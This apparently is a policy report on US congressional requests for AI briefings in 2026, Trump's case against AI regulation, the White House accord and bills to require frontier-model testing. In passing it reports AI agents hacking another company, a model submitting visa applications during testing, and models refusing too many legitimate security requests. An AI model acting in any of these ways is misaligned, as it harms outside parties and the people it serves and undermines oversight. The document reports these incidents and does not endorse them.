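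A developer outside the process cannot easily tell whether its next model will be covered or whether to plan for a month of review. Allied governments do not know whether they count as "trusted partners" who might get early access to a model and time to repair their own systems. When Axios asked about this in August, the European Union declined to comment and Britain did not reply.

Members of Congress need to see the framework to decide whether voluntary testing is enough. Without it, they cannot tell what officials may do with a model during the review or whether a company can withdraw halfway through. They also need to see the classified threshold, or they cannot tell whether it is too high to cover the models that worry them. The companies can judge some of this already, and three of them helped shape the rules.

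The Associated Press compared AI testing with car safety testing, in which government researchers crash vehicles into walls, publish the results and set national standards. Publishing AI test results carries a risk that publishing crash results does not, because details of how a model breaks into a power company could help attackers. But the administration could still publish the framework, the general categories of tests and the number of models reviewed without revealing any test questions. Officials could show members of Congress the benchmarks in a secured room and send them the framework through ordinary channels.

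## Requests to the administration for briefings, and the answers

Members of Congress began writing to the administration about frontier models a month after Anthropic announced Mythos. From early May to the end of October 2026 they made at least nine requests, ranging from a written plan to a classified briefing for the whole Senate.

| Date | Signers | What they asked about | Deadline | Form of answer | Known answer |
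|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 May | Schumer (Democrat) | Homeland Security's plan for responding to AI-enabled hacking | 1 July | Written plan | Not known |
| 13 May | 19 House Republicans and 16 House Democrats, led by Latta and Matsui | Handling the software flaws that AI finds | 30 days for the briefing, 45 for the reply | Staff-level briefing and written reply | No reply known; a June executive order covered some of the same ground |
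| 14 May | Banks (Republican) | Six sets of questions on AI and national security | 60 days | Staff-level briefing | Not known |
| 18 June | Liccardo and Lieu (Democrats), Obernolte and Franklin (Republicans) | The basis for restricting Anthropic's models | 26 June | Written reply; briefing or classified roundtable welcome | No reply known; Commerce lifted the restriction on 30 June |
| 3 August | Gillibrand, Schiff, Warner, Coons and Kelly (Democrats) | Standards and legal powers for restricting models | 30 days | Open written reply, with a classified annex if necessary | Not known |
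| 14 September | Schumer (Democrat) | Model testing, technology reaching China, defence against AI-enabled attacks | None given | Classified all-senators briefing | No known report that it took place |
| 24 September | Young (Republican) | Formal talks between the National Security Council and AI developers | Not known | Talks with developers, not a briefing for Congress | Not known |
| Early October | Warren and another Democratic senator | Industry influence on the secret testing framework | Not known | Answers from officials | Not known |
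| 29 October | Raskin and Robert Garcia (Democrats) | The president's use of AI chatbots | 11 November | Closed-door briefing | Not known |

The administration seems not to have replied publicly to any of these requests, but officials may have answered some privately. A reply normally goes to the member who made the request, and aides rarely announce that they have attended a briefing.

### The first letters, in May

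Schumer was the first to write, asking Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin on 7 May how his department would coordinate a national response to AI-enabled hacking. As a senator from Oklahoma, Mullin had asked his colleagues not to overreact to the classified briefing of 2023.

Schumer worried most about state, local, tribal and territorial governments. In September 2025, according to MeriTalk, the department had stopped funding a centre that shared cyberthreat intelligence with them, and Schumer wrote that there "could not be a worse time" to undercut its work. He cited researchers who expected models that can find software flaws to become broadly available within six to twelve months. He therefore wanted the department's plan by 1 July, including how it would send warnings in real time and get repair instructions to the people who run each system.

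The House letter that Latta and Matsui led followed six days later. The version that Representative Latta's office published shows that 35 members signed it, and MeriTalk reported the same number. Axios' *Lawmakers press White House to act on AI cyber threats* reported 32, based on a copy that Axios received before other outlets. The other three members probably signed after that.

The signatories wanted Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to bring agencies and companies together to work on seven tasks. The first was a plan for handling reports of the thousands of flaws that AI would find. Somebody would have to confirm each flaw, remove duplicates, decide which were most urgent and keep the attack code secret until a fix was ready. The signatories also wanted developers to give maintainers of widely used open-source software cheap or free access to frontier models. And they asked whether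 the government had enough legal power to deal with an imminent attack if ordinary repairs were not feasible and "involuntary patching" might be necessary.

The sixth task the signatories wanted was a process for detecting sudden jumps in a model's ability, whether in hacking, helping with weapons or AI research. For hacking, officials would measure what kinds of flaws the model could reliably find and how much it cost to find each useful one. The process would include "timely congressional briefings" whenever new abilities affected national security or critical infrastructure. Officials would then have routinely told members about the next Mythos, so members would not have had to learn about it from the press and write a letter.

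Twenty days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Its clearinghouse for software flaws does much of the first task, and its "trusted partners" resemble the vetted defenders the signatories wanted developers to give early access. But the signatories had wanted CISA to take the lead, whereas the order gave that role to the Treasury, and it left out the briefings for Congress. Axios reported that the White House was already weighing executive action when the signatories wrote their letter, so the letter may have had little influence.

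Banks wrote to five officials on 14 May and asked for a staff-level briefing within 60 days. He praised the administration's work and asked how Congress could support it, but some of his questions were difficult for an administration that preferred voluntary cooperation. He asked when the government should require companies to hand over models or test results, and what it needed to know before a release. He also asked what should happen if a company, for financial or political reasons, withheld information that mattered to national security. The June order made testing voluntary, which left that last question open.

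### Questions about the June restriction

The next two letters were about something the administration had already done. On 18 June, six days after Commerce ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, four House members sent Lutnick 12 questions. They were Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu of California and Republicans Jay Obernolte of California and Scott Franklin of Florida. They gave him only eight days to reply because the models were still unavailable, according to the letter (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026).

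Based on public accounts and conversations with experts, the four members believed that Commerce had relied on a rule meant to keep technology from foreign military intelligence services, and they asked what facts supported its use. They also cited a law that requires consultation between agencies and public notice before the government controls an emerging technology. They asked whether the department had followed that procedure and, if not, what allowed the department to skip it.

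The members also asked who had tested the model and whether other companies' models, including freely downloadable ones, had the same ability. A full answer would have let Congress check Anthropic's claim that several less capable models could find the same flaws. The members said they would welcome a briefing and, "if necessary, a classified roundtable" for their colleagues.

The government began to ease the restriction on 26 June, the letter's deadline for a reply, and lifted the rest four days later. No public evidence connects these decisions to the letter, and Anthropic's new safeguards are a more likely explanation. After that, the questions about when customers would get the models back no longer mattered, but the questions about evidence still did because Commerce could use the same power against another company.

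Democratic senators Warner, Coons, Kelly, Kirsten Gillibrand of New York and Adam Schiff of California wrote to six officials about the matter on 3 August (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They still called the security concern behind the June order "undisclosed", which suggests that Commerce had not publicly answered the House members.

The senators' nine questions were mostly about procedure. They asked how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an ability that created unacceptable risk, whether a company could present its own evidence or appeal, and whether outside experts could take part in the benchmarking. They also asked what legal power officials had used, and what records they kept, if they informally pressured a company into changing a model by raising the prospect of export controls.

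The senators also argued that Commerce owed Congress an explanation because the department's power over exports comes from a law that Congress passed. They considered it essential for the department to keep Congress fully informed about how it uses that power. This is a stronger claim than a general wish to know more about AI, but five senators in the minority cannot use it to force an answer.

The senators gave two examples to support their warning that unpredictable restrictions would help China. The share price of a Chinese AI lab under US trade restrictions had roughly doubled after the June order. And Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents, because American models refused too many of its requests. The second example is better evidence because a company had to rely on a Chinese model in an emergency, whereas share prices can double for many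 reasons. But the refusals came from the developers' own safeguards. The senators suggested that the government's unclear process might be leading developers to make their models too cautious, but they gave no evidence that this had happened here.

The senators asked for an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. Warner is vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee (Office of Senator Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). That he signed a public letter suggests either that the committee was not learning enough about Commerce's decisions or that he wanted an answer he could discuss openly.

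### Schumer's request for an all-senators briefing

By September, many senators wanted to know more about frontier models but had few ways to learn about them firsthand. McDaniel (2026) reported in *As Congress confronts AI* that Senate offices could use chatbots such as ChatGPT but were not authorised to use the more advanced tools at the centre of the debate.

On 14 September, two days after Amodei published his essay, Schumer called on the administration to give all 100 senators a classified briefing. He said in a press statement that "warning bells" were ringing louder and argued for "serious guardrails that earn the trust of the American public". The Stochastic Parrot's *Schumer Asks for a Classified Briefing on AI* (2026), an automated comparison of coverage by 15 outlets, found that the outlets agreed on what he was demanding. The local news site FingerLakes1.com gave a detailed summary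 in *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026).

Schumer first wanted officials to explain how they test frontier models before release, how they assess potentially severe risks and what safeguards are in place. He complained that the administration had not published its testing framework, which it could have done without a classified briefing. In such a briefing, officials could have told senators whether any existing model had reached the threshold for a "covered frontier model".

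Second, Schumer asked what the administration was doing to keep advanced AI chips, chipmaking equipment and other critical American technology out of China, where they could support the country's technological and military development. He focused on hardware, but "other" technology could include stolen models.

The third was defence against AI-enabled attacks on hospitals, water systems, energy grids, schools, election systems and telecommunications networks. His May letter to Mullin had covered a similar subject. If Homeland Security had sent him its plan by the July deadline, the plan had evidently not satisfied him.

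Covering these subjects would have required officials from at least the NSA, Commerce and Homeland Security. Schumer did not name the officials he wanted or propose a date. He said Congress might need to act if the administration did not, but he did not announce a new bill.

Schumer based the request on the industry's warnings about the speed and dangers of AI development, and presented no evidence of his own that a particular model had caused harm. The warnings that month were mainly about losing control of AI. The testing part of the briefing could have covered that danger, but his other two subjects were older security problems that AI may make worse. Officials already work on both, which made the request easier to answer.

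### No known date for the briefing

The administration does not appear to have publicly accepted or refused Schumer's request. On the day he made it, Trump wrote online that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Thune told reporters that Congress had "a job to do" on AI, according to Kight and colleagues. They did not quote either man on the proposed briefing.

Nine days later, Thune told Kight that he thought the threats were real and that Trump was "not really dug in" against guardrails (*Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*, 2026). As majority leader, Thune could have arranged a briefing himself, but there is no public sign that he did or that he tried to stop one.

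The briefing most likely never happened, though the available evidence does not prove this. No known report says that it had taken place by early December, and a session for 100 senators would have been difficult to hold unnoticed. In 2023, reporters questioned many senators as they left the equivalent session. There is also indirect evidence from the senators themselves. In early October, two Democratic senators were still asking about the unpublished testing framework. On 19 November, Hickenlooper complained to Democratic leaders that the Senate was acting too slowly and proposed a select committee on AI to help it keep up, but he did not mention a briefing.

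The administration was already wary of sharing secrets with Congress. In June 2025, the White House decided to limit the classified intelligence it shared with lawmakers after an alleged leak during the conflict with Iran, according to Axios' *Trump stops sharing* (2025). An administration source complained that material leaked almost as soon as officials put it on the system for sharing intelligence with Congress. Johnson supported the White House, while Schumer asked what Trump was hiding.

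Fear of leaks may also have been a reason against an AI briefing, particularly one for all 100 senators, but nobody in the administration is known to have said so. Officials later briefed senators privately on peace talks with Iran, so the administration was willing to discuss a sensitive subject with them. Schumer called that session "delayed, deficient, and devoid of details" in the Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer Statement After Trump Admin Delivers Delayed And Deficient Briefing*.

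### Three more letters and an unrelated briefing

On 24 September, Todd Young instead asked Secretary of State Rubio to arrange formal discussions between the National Security Council, AI developers and cybersecurity experts, according to Gold. The council advises the president, so these talks would have helped the White House understand the threats but would not necessarily have informed Congress. The request makes sense if Young thought the government's main problem was its own lack of knowledge. It would be less useful to a senator who had to vote on a bill and wanted to know what officials had already learned.

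Elizabeth Warren and another Democratic senator sent a letter in early October asking how much the industry had influenced the testing framework. Gold described their letter as part of a sustained Democratic push for answers. Their question is difficult to answer unless the framework is published, because outsiders need to compare the final text with what the companies requested.

On 29 October, Jamie Raskin of Maryland and Robert Garcia of California, the top Democrats on the House Judiciary and Oversight Committees, asked for a closed-door White House briefing by 11 November on Trump's own use of AI. They cited reports that Trump had spent hours in December 2025 talking to Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, and had asked it how Venezuelans would respond to the capture of their president, Nicolás Maduro.

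Raskin and Garcia asked who could see what Trump and his staff typed into chatbots, how the White House protected these conversations from hackers, and whether it kept them. They argued that the conversations are official records, which belong to the public under the Presidential Records Act of 1978. Wilkinson (2026), in *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, reported that they also asked about contracts with AI companies and past incidents that had raised concerns. Their letter was about the harm a model can do, even under human control, if a president relies on its bad advice. The earlier letters had largely passed over this danger.

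On 24 November, intelligence officials gave congressional staff a classified briefing about Alice Huang, a former executive at a Singaporean cloud company, and her ties to China and to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The briefing was not about the dangers of AI. Her former company had reportedly bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and was under investigation for allegedly breaching US export controls. *US intelligence agencies reportedly brief Congress about Alice Huang* (Deutscher, 2026) says that the Justice Department had stated earlier in the month that officials had not concluded she was a spy.

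This briefing touched on Schumer's second subject, since it involved a possible route for American chips to reach China, but it did not fulfill his request. Only aides from the House and Senate intelligence committees attended, and the officials reportedly left out their most sensitive information. Still, the briefing took place less than four weeks after the New York Times first reported the story. Officials can evidently arrange a classified briefing quickly when the subject is espionage, which they are used to discussing with those two committees.

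### What each party asked for

Of the nine requests, five came from Democrats, two from Republicans, and two from members of both parties jointly. The parties also tended to ask for different things.

Only Schumer's September request required a classified session. The four House members in June and the five Democratic senators in August allowed for classified material but did not require it. No Republican is known to have asked the administration for a classified AI session without Democratic co-signers. Banks asked for a staff-level briefing, as did the 19 Republicans and 16 Democrats who signed the Latta letter. Democrats acting alone did not request staff-level briefings but sought written answers three times. Members of both parties jointly sought written answers twice.

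Each party's preferred format fits its position. A staff-level briefing helps members of the president's party draft a bill without attracting much attention or embarrassing the president. Members of the minority can publish written answers, or point to a missed deadline if the administration doesn't reply in time. A briefing for all senators can also inform those outside the relevant committees, but it requires far more of the administration.

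The count probably exaggerates the difference in how much the parties wanted to know. Republicans can more easily call an official or ask a committee chair from their own party to arrange a briefing, and such conversations leave no public letter. Some also sought information without requesting it for themselves, as Budd did in June by asking the White House to let CAISI keep publishing its research. With only nine requests, one more letter from either party would noticeably change the proportions.

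### Whether the requests were political messaging

Several of these requests have features suggesting that they were meant mainly to show voters that the other party is failing. Schumer made his September request in a press statement seven weeks before the midterm elections, and the Washington Examiner, citing Punchbowl News, reported on his plans beforehand. Raskin and Garcia wrote five days before the election and called Grok a "Hitler-friendly chatbot", which suggests they did not expect a cooperative reply.

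The same request for a briefing can be both a serious inquiry to officials and a political attack meant for the public. The August letter was sober and accepted that the administration might have been responding to real security concerns. But in a press release from her office, Senator Gillibrand called the administration's policy "a disaster" and said it was pushing the world towards Chinese alternatives.

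Hickenlooper was the most open about political advantage. He wrote to Schumer and Van Hollen that Democrats had "a two-year audition" before the presidential election and that a select committee could help make them the party Americans trust on AI (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). But he was writing to his own party's leaders about who should be the next majority leader, so it was natural to appeal to the party's interests. He also wanted the committee to have enough power and resources to help the whole Senate keep up with the technology.

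The messaging explanation fits some requests better than others. It fits the Latta letter poorly, since more Republicans than Democrats signed it and the administration was Republican. Obernolte and Franklin had little to gain politically from questioning their own president's Commerce Department. Banks praised the administration and asked only for a briefing for aides. These members asked detailed questions whose answers would help anyone drafting a law.

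Schumer's September request is harder to judge. He was interested in AI long before the election campaign, having organised the 2023 briefings under a Democratic president and written to Mullin four months before Coxon's resignation alarmed Congress. A classified briefing would also have given him little to use in a campaign, because he could not have repeated the secrets he heard. But the request itself was public, and he could criticise the administration for refusing it or for giving an inadequate briefing. He criticised the Iran briefing in this way, demanding that Rubio give the same explanation in public and under oath.

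He probably wanted both the information and the political benefit. The request was more than a gesture because the administration could have granted it without a new law or a change in its AI policy. The same day, some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the recess until Congress passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. That demand was much less realistic, since the House had only a few days left in session and no bill was close to passing.

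If the request was insincere, the administration could have exposed that most easily by answering promptly. Officials had already explained the testing framework to companies in August, so they had some kind of presentation ready. Giving it to senators would have removed one of the Democrats' main complaints before the election.

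## The President's case against new rules

On 14 September, the day Schumer asked for a classified briefing for the whole Senate, President Trump argued in a series of posts on Truth Social, his social media site, that AI needed no new rules. He had now rejected such rules three days in a row, as Scribner (2026) noted in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*. House Speaker Mike Johnson made a calmer case against regulation the next day. Both argued that people were exaggerating the danger and that new rules could make the country lose its lead over China. Trump added that the government already had enough power over AI companies, and he questioned the motives of the executives who were asking for rules.

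### What Trump and Johnson said

Trump wrote that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" was a hoax, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He wrote that the only control AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". In other posts quoted by Salon, he called himself the "Hoax Buster" and mocked the idea of robots "marching into our cities". He also compared the warnings with climate change and his two impeachments, which he considers hoaxes too.

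He also made an economic argument, telling people not to "kill the Golden Goose". He wrote that they were worried about AI only because the United States was so far ahead, and claimed there was a conspiracy against AI and data centres that pleased only China. The Associated Press reported that AI construction had accounted for a large share of economic growth in his second term, and that stocks slipped that morning at the prospect of slower construction.

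Trump therefore has real growth to protect, and a long pause in AI development could leave expensive new data centres underused. The argument is weaker against a testing requirement, because delaying one model by a few weeks would not stop anyone from building a data centre. Many voters also oppose data centres near their homes.

Johnson told reporters on 15 September that fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated. He said of AI companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," and thought those that wanted to slow down should do so. He opposed a moratorium on AI development because "we will lose our edge to China", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

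### Whether the danger is a hoax

There are good reasons to doubt the most extreme warnings. Hubinger's forecast of extinction was a personal judgement, and the Hugging Face attack did little economic damage. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has also called the risks overblown. On 14 September, Trump phoned him during a live interview at a technology conference in Los Angeles and told the audience over speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over", as Basu (2026) reported in *I am the Hoax Buster*.

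But Trump gave no evidence of the deliberate deception that the word "hoax" implies. OpenAI's agents did break into another company, and OpenAI is unlikely to have invented an account of the attack that brought it a Senate investigation. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator from North Carolina, also disputed the word "hoax", although he agreed with Trump that industry should take the lead on regulation.

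Trump's claim also fits poorly with his own administration's secret tests of how well frontier models can hack. His defenders could coherently argue that an AI takeover is a fantasy while AI-assisted hacking is an ordinary security problem, but his phrase "all other things bad" covers much more than a takeover. He also claimed that his administration had already stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things, which implies that an AI company could do something dangerous.

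The secret tests cover only hacking, so they can't show that the President is right about a takeover either. If officials had other evidence that the fear was unfounded, they could have presented it to senators in the briefing Schumer wanted.

Trump could also have answered some critics by publishing the framework for the tests. A group of AI policy advocates asked him to do so on 9 September, in a letter released by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) began by thanking the administration for its efforts to advance AI "in an innovative and safe manner", so the signatories were not accusing it of doing nothing.

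### Existing power over the companies

Trump wrote, "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" Two weeks later, he named the Justice Department and the FBI as sources of regulation, according to *After AI lunch, Trump backs self-regulation and plans to rename AI* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The President's case against new rules is partly right. Prosecutors can already charge people who use AI to commit crimes, and victims can sue. In June, the Commerce Department, with only a letter, made Anthropic switch off two of its most capable models.

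Criminal law is less useful when an AI system causes harm that nobody intended. Federal computer-crime law generally requires that a person knowingly or intentionally broke into a system, but nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. Prosecutors also usually act after the damage is done. Export controls can work faster, but Congress wrote them to keep technology from foreigners, and the June restriction left the companies unsure what standard they had to meet.

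The government's other major action against Anthropic was to designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of defence work. This had little to do with making its models safer. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon applied the label after the government refused to accept any restrictions. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by 2 to 1 on 25 September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

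The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August, however, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The dispute supports Trump's claim that he has power over AI companies, but it is poor evidence that existing powers will keep AI safe, because he used that power against a company that wanted more limits on its technology.

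The administration has also tried to reduce existing law. In 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws to a large budget bill. Supporters argued that developers could not work under 50 different sets of rules. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, with Tillis casting the only vote to keep it. The margin overstates the opposition, since Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed.

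That December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In it, he also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. The order could not cancel state laws, so Trump also told officials to draft a federal law that would override them. The complaint about 50 sets of rules is a reasonable argument for a single national standard, but not for having no standard, which Trump seemed to want in September when he wrote that a strong president was enough.

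A president's personal judgement is also an unstable safeguard, because the next president may have different views. Trump, for example, revoked Biden's order on AI oversight when he returned to office. The Associated Press noted that he did not issue a fuller order of his own until more than 16 months later.

Josh Hawley's reply to the White House was friendlier than most. He told Roll Call that he was glad the administration was already doing some testing informally, but wanted to "put a little more process around it" so that it would continue. His bill with Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test advanced AI, including for loss of control. Republicans can support this reply without criticising Trump, because it only requires them to accept that someone else will eventually be president.

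### The race with China

American rules bind American developers, and Chinese developers can keep working while their American rivals wait for approval. If the leading country gains a lasting military or economic advantage, even a modest delay could hurt the United States. The American lead may also be narrow in some areas. In June, Anthropic found in tests that a Chinese model could identify the same software flaws that had worried the Commerce Department.

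This is a strong argument against a long pause by the United States alone, which is what Johnson was opposing. Sanders wants a pause, but many other lawmakers are asking for tests, reports or a way to shut a dangerous model down. Trump has accepted a little delay himself. His June order included voluntary 30-day reviews, which he evidently thought were compatible with staying ahead of China.

Some rules could also protect the American lead. If every company had to guard its model weights properly, Chinese spies would be less likely to steal them, and no company could save money by neglecting security. Winning the race is worthwhile only if the winner can control the AI it builds.

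Another reply is that China might also accept some limits. Gold (2026) argued in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasted even with the position of China's leader, Xi Jinping. During Xi's visit to Washington in late September, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump was unenthusiastic and asked why he would want to do anything when his country was leading.

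A channel for discussing incidents is much less than a limit on development, and China could secretly break a stricter agreement. But Trump has made it harder to find out whether a workable agreement exists. His administration had already rejected global governance of AI at a summit in India in February, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). ABC News' *Top AI leaders to meet with Trump at White House* (2026) reported that he repeated before meeting AI executives in September that the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate the technology. Amodei and Altman both wanted the government to help with international coordination, which would address the risk Johnson described.

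### The motives of the executives

Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". David Sacks, an investor and podcaster who advises him on AI, has blamed the alarm on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. According to Basu, Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested in September that the latest warnings were a coordinated "psyop" connected with the elections and with competition from open-source AI.

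Companies sometimes ask for regulation. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, backed the 2009 law that let the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco, and its rivals complained that the law would protect the market leader. AI executives could have a similar motive, but they would not protect their profits by asking for rules that would bankrupt them, so Trump's question gives a reason to think they are sincere. Palihapitiya's accusation is more plausible because it assumes that Anthropic wants rules it can afford and smaller developers cannot.

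Anthropic gave investors the same warning in its leaked share prospectus, writing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The warning is unlikely to be marketing, but it is not very strong evidence of danger either, since lawyers routinely list remote risks in a prospectus to protect the company from lawsuits.

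Opponents of regulation also have financial interests. AFP's *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026) reports that Trump has taken advice from Huang as well as Sacks. Huang's company sells chips to AI developers, who would buy them more slowly if they slowed development. Because both sides have money at stake, members of Congress have good reason to want test results from people without a financial interest.

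### The White House lunch and the accord

Johnson had said on 15 September that he and Trump were "summoning" AI leaders to the White House. The lunch took place on 29 September. Amodei raised safety concerns there, according to a chief executive who attended. Alex Karp of the software company Palantir said on the way in that the industry had to acknowledge the risks it knew about. Altman did not attend and sent OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, Stanciuc reported.

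That day Trump promised he would "never stifle the growth" of AI and would not support guardrails. After the lunch, he announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment he had signed with the leaders of six companies. In the one-page accord, the companies promised to set up strong internal controls, have an independent outside auditor check whether the controls work, and form a committee of board members to review what internal and external auditors find.

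Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce it in court. Rugaber and colleagues pointed out that the companies had already adopted or promised some of its measures. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought it balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including on safety. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, doubted that the country should rely so heavily on companies to police themselves when failures would become more serious as models improved.

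OpenAI's recent record gave both of them evidence. The day before the lunch, the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, as Johnson would hope. But on the day of the lunch, according to Basu, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A company may be careful with only some of its models, and the accord doesn't penalize it for being careless with the rest.

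When Johnson advises companies to slow down if they want to, he also overlooks the competitive pressure that Schumer pointed out in 2023 and the legal obstacles to a joint slowdown that Amodei mentioned in his essay.

Tillis suggested a compromise, telling Roll Call that the industry should start "a kind of Manhattan Project" to work out how to regulate itself and what would be needed to punish anyone who broke the rules. Congress could then turn some of those rules into law. The accord allows for this, as its signers agreed that it might "over time" make sense to codify its measures. Amodei called the accord "a start", but Sacks made it sound finished, writing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to Trump's leadership.

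### How far Trump's position moved by December

Trump expressed concern about the dangers of AI before becoming a leading opponent of regulation, as Wilkins (2026) noted in *Trump Handlers Cut Event*. When a reporter raised his "hoax" remark after the September lunch, staff ended the press session, which was already winding down. He is not known to have withdrawn the remark.

The public evidence of disagreement inside the White House is mostly indirect. Trump cancelled the May signing of the testing order because he did not like the text, according to Newsday. Some officials thought the final version duplicated the work of the Commerce Department's testing centre. This suggests that some of his staff wanted more government review than he did, but it does not show that anyone was pressing him to accept a binding law. Thune's view that Trump was "not really dug in" against guardrails may have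 been partly wishful, since Thune was writing an AI bill.

After the lunch, the administration became more active without asking Congress for new safety rules. On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, with three other officials, including Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission. It reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, according to Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026). The group has no legal authority of its own, as Stan (2026) noted in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, but the agencies its leaders run do.

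A State Department spokesman said the task force took its first action after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). By mid-October the task force had told AI developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The administration would have had no reason to ask for these reports if it considered every such danger imaginary.

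On 3 December, the leaders of the task force and the companies agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's main goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The six companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Their deadlines for control standards and board reviews fall in January, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

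Trump had earlier said that AI needed only a strong president. He was now overseeing a timetable for outside audits, but he had not accepted the binding rules that many lawmakers wanted. The companies will hire their own auditors. Because the accord remains voluntary, a company that misses a deadline or ignores a bad audit would not be breaking the law.

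## Bills to require testing and oversight, and why none has passed

A company that ignores its promises under the White House accord breaks no law. Members of Congress had put forward at least five proposals for binding rules before the companies signed the accord, but none had passed by early December 2026.

| Proposal | Systems covered | Main duties | Enforcer | Penalty | What Congress would learn |
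|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley, Blumenthal) | Those that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train | Take part in federal testing; hand over code, data and weights on request | Energy Department | At least $1 million a day | A plan for oversight within 360 days, then yearly updates |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte, Trahan) | The same, with more duties for bigger companies | Publish safety frameworks and model reports; report incidents; pay for audits | Commerce Department; federal and state attorneys general | Up to $1 million a day per violation; up to $10 million for defying an emergency order | Each emergency order within three days; regular reports |
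| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Moran) | Those that took over $100 million of computing to develop, at companies earning at least $500 million a year from them | Keep the ability to shut systems down; report incidents within 15 days | Homeland Security | Up to $2 million a day; up to $20 million for defying an order | A report on each order |
| Senate draft (Thune, Klobuchar, Cruz) | Frontier models | Take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophic harm | Commerce Department | Not public | Not public |
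| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders, Casar) | Superintelligence; other advanced AI during a pause | Stop development | A new cabinet-level agency | "Corporate death penalty"; up to 20 years in prison | Not known |

### Classified tests in the Energy Department

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the oldest of these bills in September 2025. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would cover any system that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Its developer would have to join a testing programme and give the Energy Department whatever it needed for the tests, including the model's weights. A developer that refused could not sell the system, give outsiders access or release it as open source.

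The department's laboratories already do secret technical work, including designing American nuclear weapons. Its testers would attack a model's safeguards at least as hard as they expected real attackers to. They would estimate how likely the model was to escape control, deceive its developer, threaten critical infrastructure or become a weapon for an adversary. They would also consider harm to civil liberties, economic competition and jobs, which is much harder to test for in a laboratory.

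The definition of loss of control is too broad to be useful by itself. It covers any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction", so a chatbot that wrote 300 words when someone asked for 200 would qualify. Testers would have to decide which failures mattered.

Hawley and Blumenthal designed the programme largely to inform Congress. The Energy Secretary would have 360 days to recommend a plan for permanent oversight, based on the test results, and would update it every year. The plan would cover licensing, monitoring of AI hardware and the possible need for a new agency. The programme would also develop options for managing superintelligence, including nationalisation. It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

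Members would then regularly receive much of what they had to request by letter in 2026. The bill would classify the tests but does not specify how much of the yearly plan the public could read.

### Published frameworks and licensed verifiers

On 23 July 2026, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a much longer bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), with two more sponsors from each party. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations but places more duties on larger developers.

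Every developer above the threshold would have to publish a report on a new model by the day of its release, including the results of any risk assessments the developer did under its safety framework. The developer would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about a critical safety incident, such as stolen weights or loss of control.

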